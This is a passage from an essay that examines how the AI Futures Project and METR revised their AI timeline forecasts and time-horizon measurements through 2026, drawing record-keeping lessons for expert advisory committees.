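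The year in the title was the one the group considered most likely, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder, had already moved his median to 2028 by the time the story came out. The group mentioned this in a footnote and kept the dates, because changing them would have taken a lot of time.

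Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with "lots of uncertainty". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he wrote that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry at having been misled.

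Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". Kokotajlo's revision does not support that claim, since a median of 2030 leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date. Marcus was right that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as the story described. This is true of any detailed scenario, so "best guess" was a poor label for the whole story.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the group added a note near the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were later. The confusion continued in January 2026, when the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding would probably arrive in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027".

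The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to several articles about those changes. Some compared the old most likely year with new medians. Some attributed dates to Kokotajlo that came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings, which the group's website showed by default. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it changed the website's default.

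The AI Futures Project labelled its next scenario more clearly. In July 2026, it introduced *AI 2040: Plan A* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios called it a proposal. The title still includes a year, but this is when the project recommends that the world build superintelligence, after a deliberate delay.

### The criticism of the model

The group published a statistical model alongside *AI 2027*. In mid-2025, an online critic reviewed the model's code and objected mainly to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the one before.

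Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All the doublings together then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months whatever its starting length. A milestone 12 doublings away takes about 36 months to reach, and one 16 doublings away takes about 41. A system with a horizon one-sixteenth as long would therefore reach the same milestone only about five months later, compared with 20 months later if every doubling took five months. The forecast date depends mostly on the assumed 10% reduction and very little on the measured horizons of today's systems.

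The AI Futures Project withdrew one of its arguments for accelerating doublings but kept the idea. It also admitted that a graph it had posted on social media did not represent the model's typical results. In December 2025 it replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). By August 2026, the group had listed disagreement about accelerating doublings among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. An official who read only the story would not have known how heavily its dates depended on the assumption that doublings would accelerate.

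### Seven dates and three milestones

The group has kept changing its forecasts since. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland for three milestones:

- AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks
- an automated coder, meaning that an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding
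- a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Results of the first model; the gap between test scores and real work |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
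| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than the story; early results of the new model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (was late 2029) | Mid-2030 (was early 2032) | METR's revised measure; new AI models |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods, using programmers' speed and company revenue |
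| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (was about the end of 2028) | 2027 (was about 2030) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The series is hard to follow because its milestones change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) addressed this by adding that the medians for AGI had also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Readers needed that information to compare April's forecasts with January's.

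The same post separates new data from changed judgements. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and lowered this to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Task length must double about 1.6 times to go from one year to three, and he estimated four months per doubling, so this judgement accounts for roughly six months of the change.

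Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later four times in a row, counting a shift from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, and then sooner three times in a row. Long runs in one direction can mean that a forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news. But this is weak evidence of that, because seven coin flips would switch between heads and tails at most once about 11% of the time.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) includes a model simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

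The forecast depends heavily on the starting estimate of uplift. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of about 4, which would put the milestone in September 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting at 1.04 puts the milestone in spring 2030, two and a half years later.

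Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date. The methods are not fully independent, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group also acknowledges that it might have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views.

The AI Futures Project also admitted in August that it had never made clear whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Its members had made different assumptions about this. The group chose to forecast what would happen without a slowdown and edited its older material to match. Its published figures are therefore projections, although the group still calls them forecasts.

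### The latest position

METR spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. It found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration (80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used these findings in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

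All the writers now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their methods give median arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They tried to find out why the August model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues opened the post by saying that they were publishing quickly, that the modelling might contain errors, and that errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. This gives readers much more information than the label "advance unedited version". But the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. If the chance of an intelligence explosion in 2027 is 50% without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the unconditional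 forecast is 40%.

The revision also depends mainly on METR's heavily redacted report. Naam gives another reason to doubt it. On OpenAI's own research work, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Zvi, by contrast, argues that many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described the same acceleration. A committee could accept both arguments by moving its forecast earlier and keeping a wide range.

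### METR's new version of its measure

METR also had to revise its measurements, and in January 2026 it replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measure with version 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and moved its tests to Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. It explained that it left out the rest because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the surrounding software, or were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

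METR keeps both versions on its website, with the data and the code. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but the trend, which most forecasters use, became steeper. The AI Futures Project had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Partly because of version 1.1, Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

A trend can change even if every estimate stays within its interval. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, released a year later, has a horizon of four hours, which gives a doubling time of 6 months. If a new method lowers the first figure by 20% and raises the second by 20%, the later horizon becomes six times the earlier one, and the doubling time falls to 4.6 months. A body that revises a set of figures should therefore report separately whether the individual figures changed and whether the trend changed.

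In March, METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. Its software had added a penalty to the calculation, so it did not find the values that best fitted the data. The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon *h* and a number β for how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is:

*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50% horizon, *h*, is eight hours, the 80% horizon is two hours when β is 1 and 30 minutes when β is 0.5. A mistake in β can therefore distort the 80% horizon even when the 50% horizon is right. METR called this error a "mistake", dated the correction and described what the software had done before the fix. In its statement on the Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC did not name the false claim it was correcting.

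METR also published a list of the measure's limits in January. It noted that top engineers would finish the tasks faster than the people it had timed, and that it had ignored failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons (METR). Outsiders could use the list to decide what to check. In November, ErnestScribbler used a reanalysis to estimate the effect of ignoring the failures, and found that including them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

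METR wrote in its progress report for February 2026, only a month after the release of version 1.1, that the best systems had nearly saturated the expanded set of tasks too.

### What a committee could copy

A committee could adopt METR's practices almost unchanged, because they require good records but no agreement about the future. It could also follow the format of the AI Futures Project's dated history of each person's median forecast, which gives a quotation or a reason for most changes. That history goes back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's median was about 2070. A similar history for the statement "current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control" would show officials when the experts last confirmed it.

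In 2024, Lifland's median forecast moved from 2038 to 2035, and he writes that he forgets why. This shows why forecasters should record their reasons for a revision when they make it. A named individual can admit to forgetting and keep most readers' trust, but a UN panel probably could not.

The group also grades its old predictions. In August 2026, it estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and listed clear misses, such as its prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. It disclosed that it had dropped some older predictions, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the roughly 65% it gave in April. A committee should settle in advance which predictions will be graded and have someone outside the committee grade them.

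Advisory bodies would find it harder to adopt the group's practice of publishing personal forecasts. In August, its three forecasters used the same model and still disagreed widely about when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Brendan Halstead gave the same chance for January 2050 and Lifland for October 2070. Forty committee members would be unlikely to agree on a single forecast, but they could publish the median and spread of their separate estimates, anonymously if their employers objected to names.

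A small group can also publish a revision as soon as its members finish the calculations, but a committee usually has to approve a text first. The committee could authorise a few named members to issue a one-paragraph notice that a finding is under review, giving the reason and a date for the full revision.

An advisory body should also keep a list of the officials it has briefed. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, and six weeks later his group published much earlier forecast dates. A blog post may not reach the senators who heard him, so a committee that revises its forecast after a briefing should write directly to the officials who attended.
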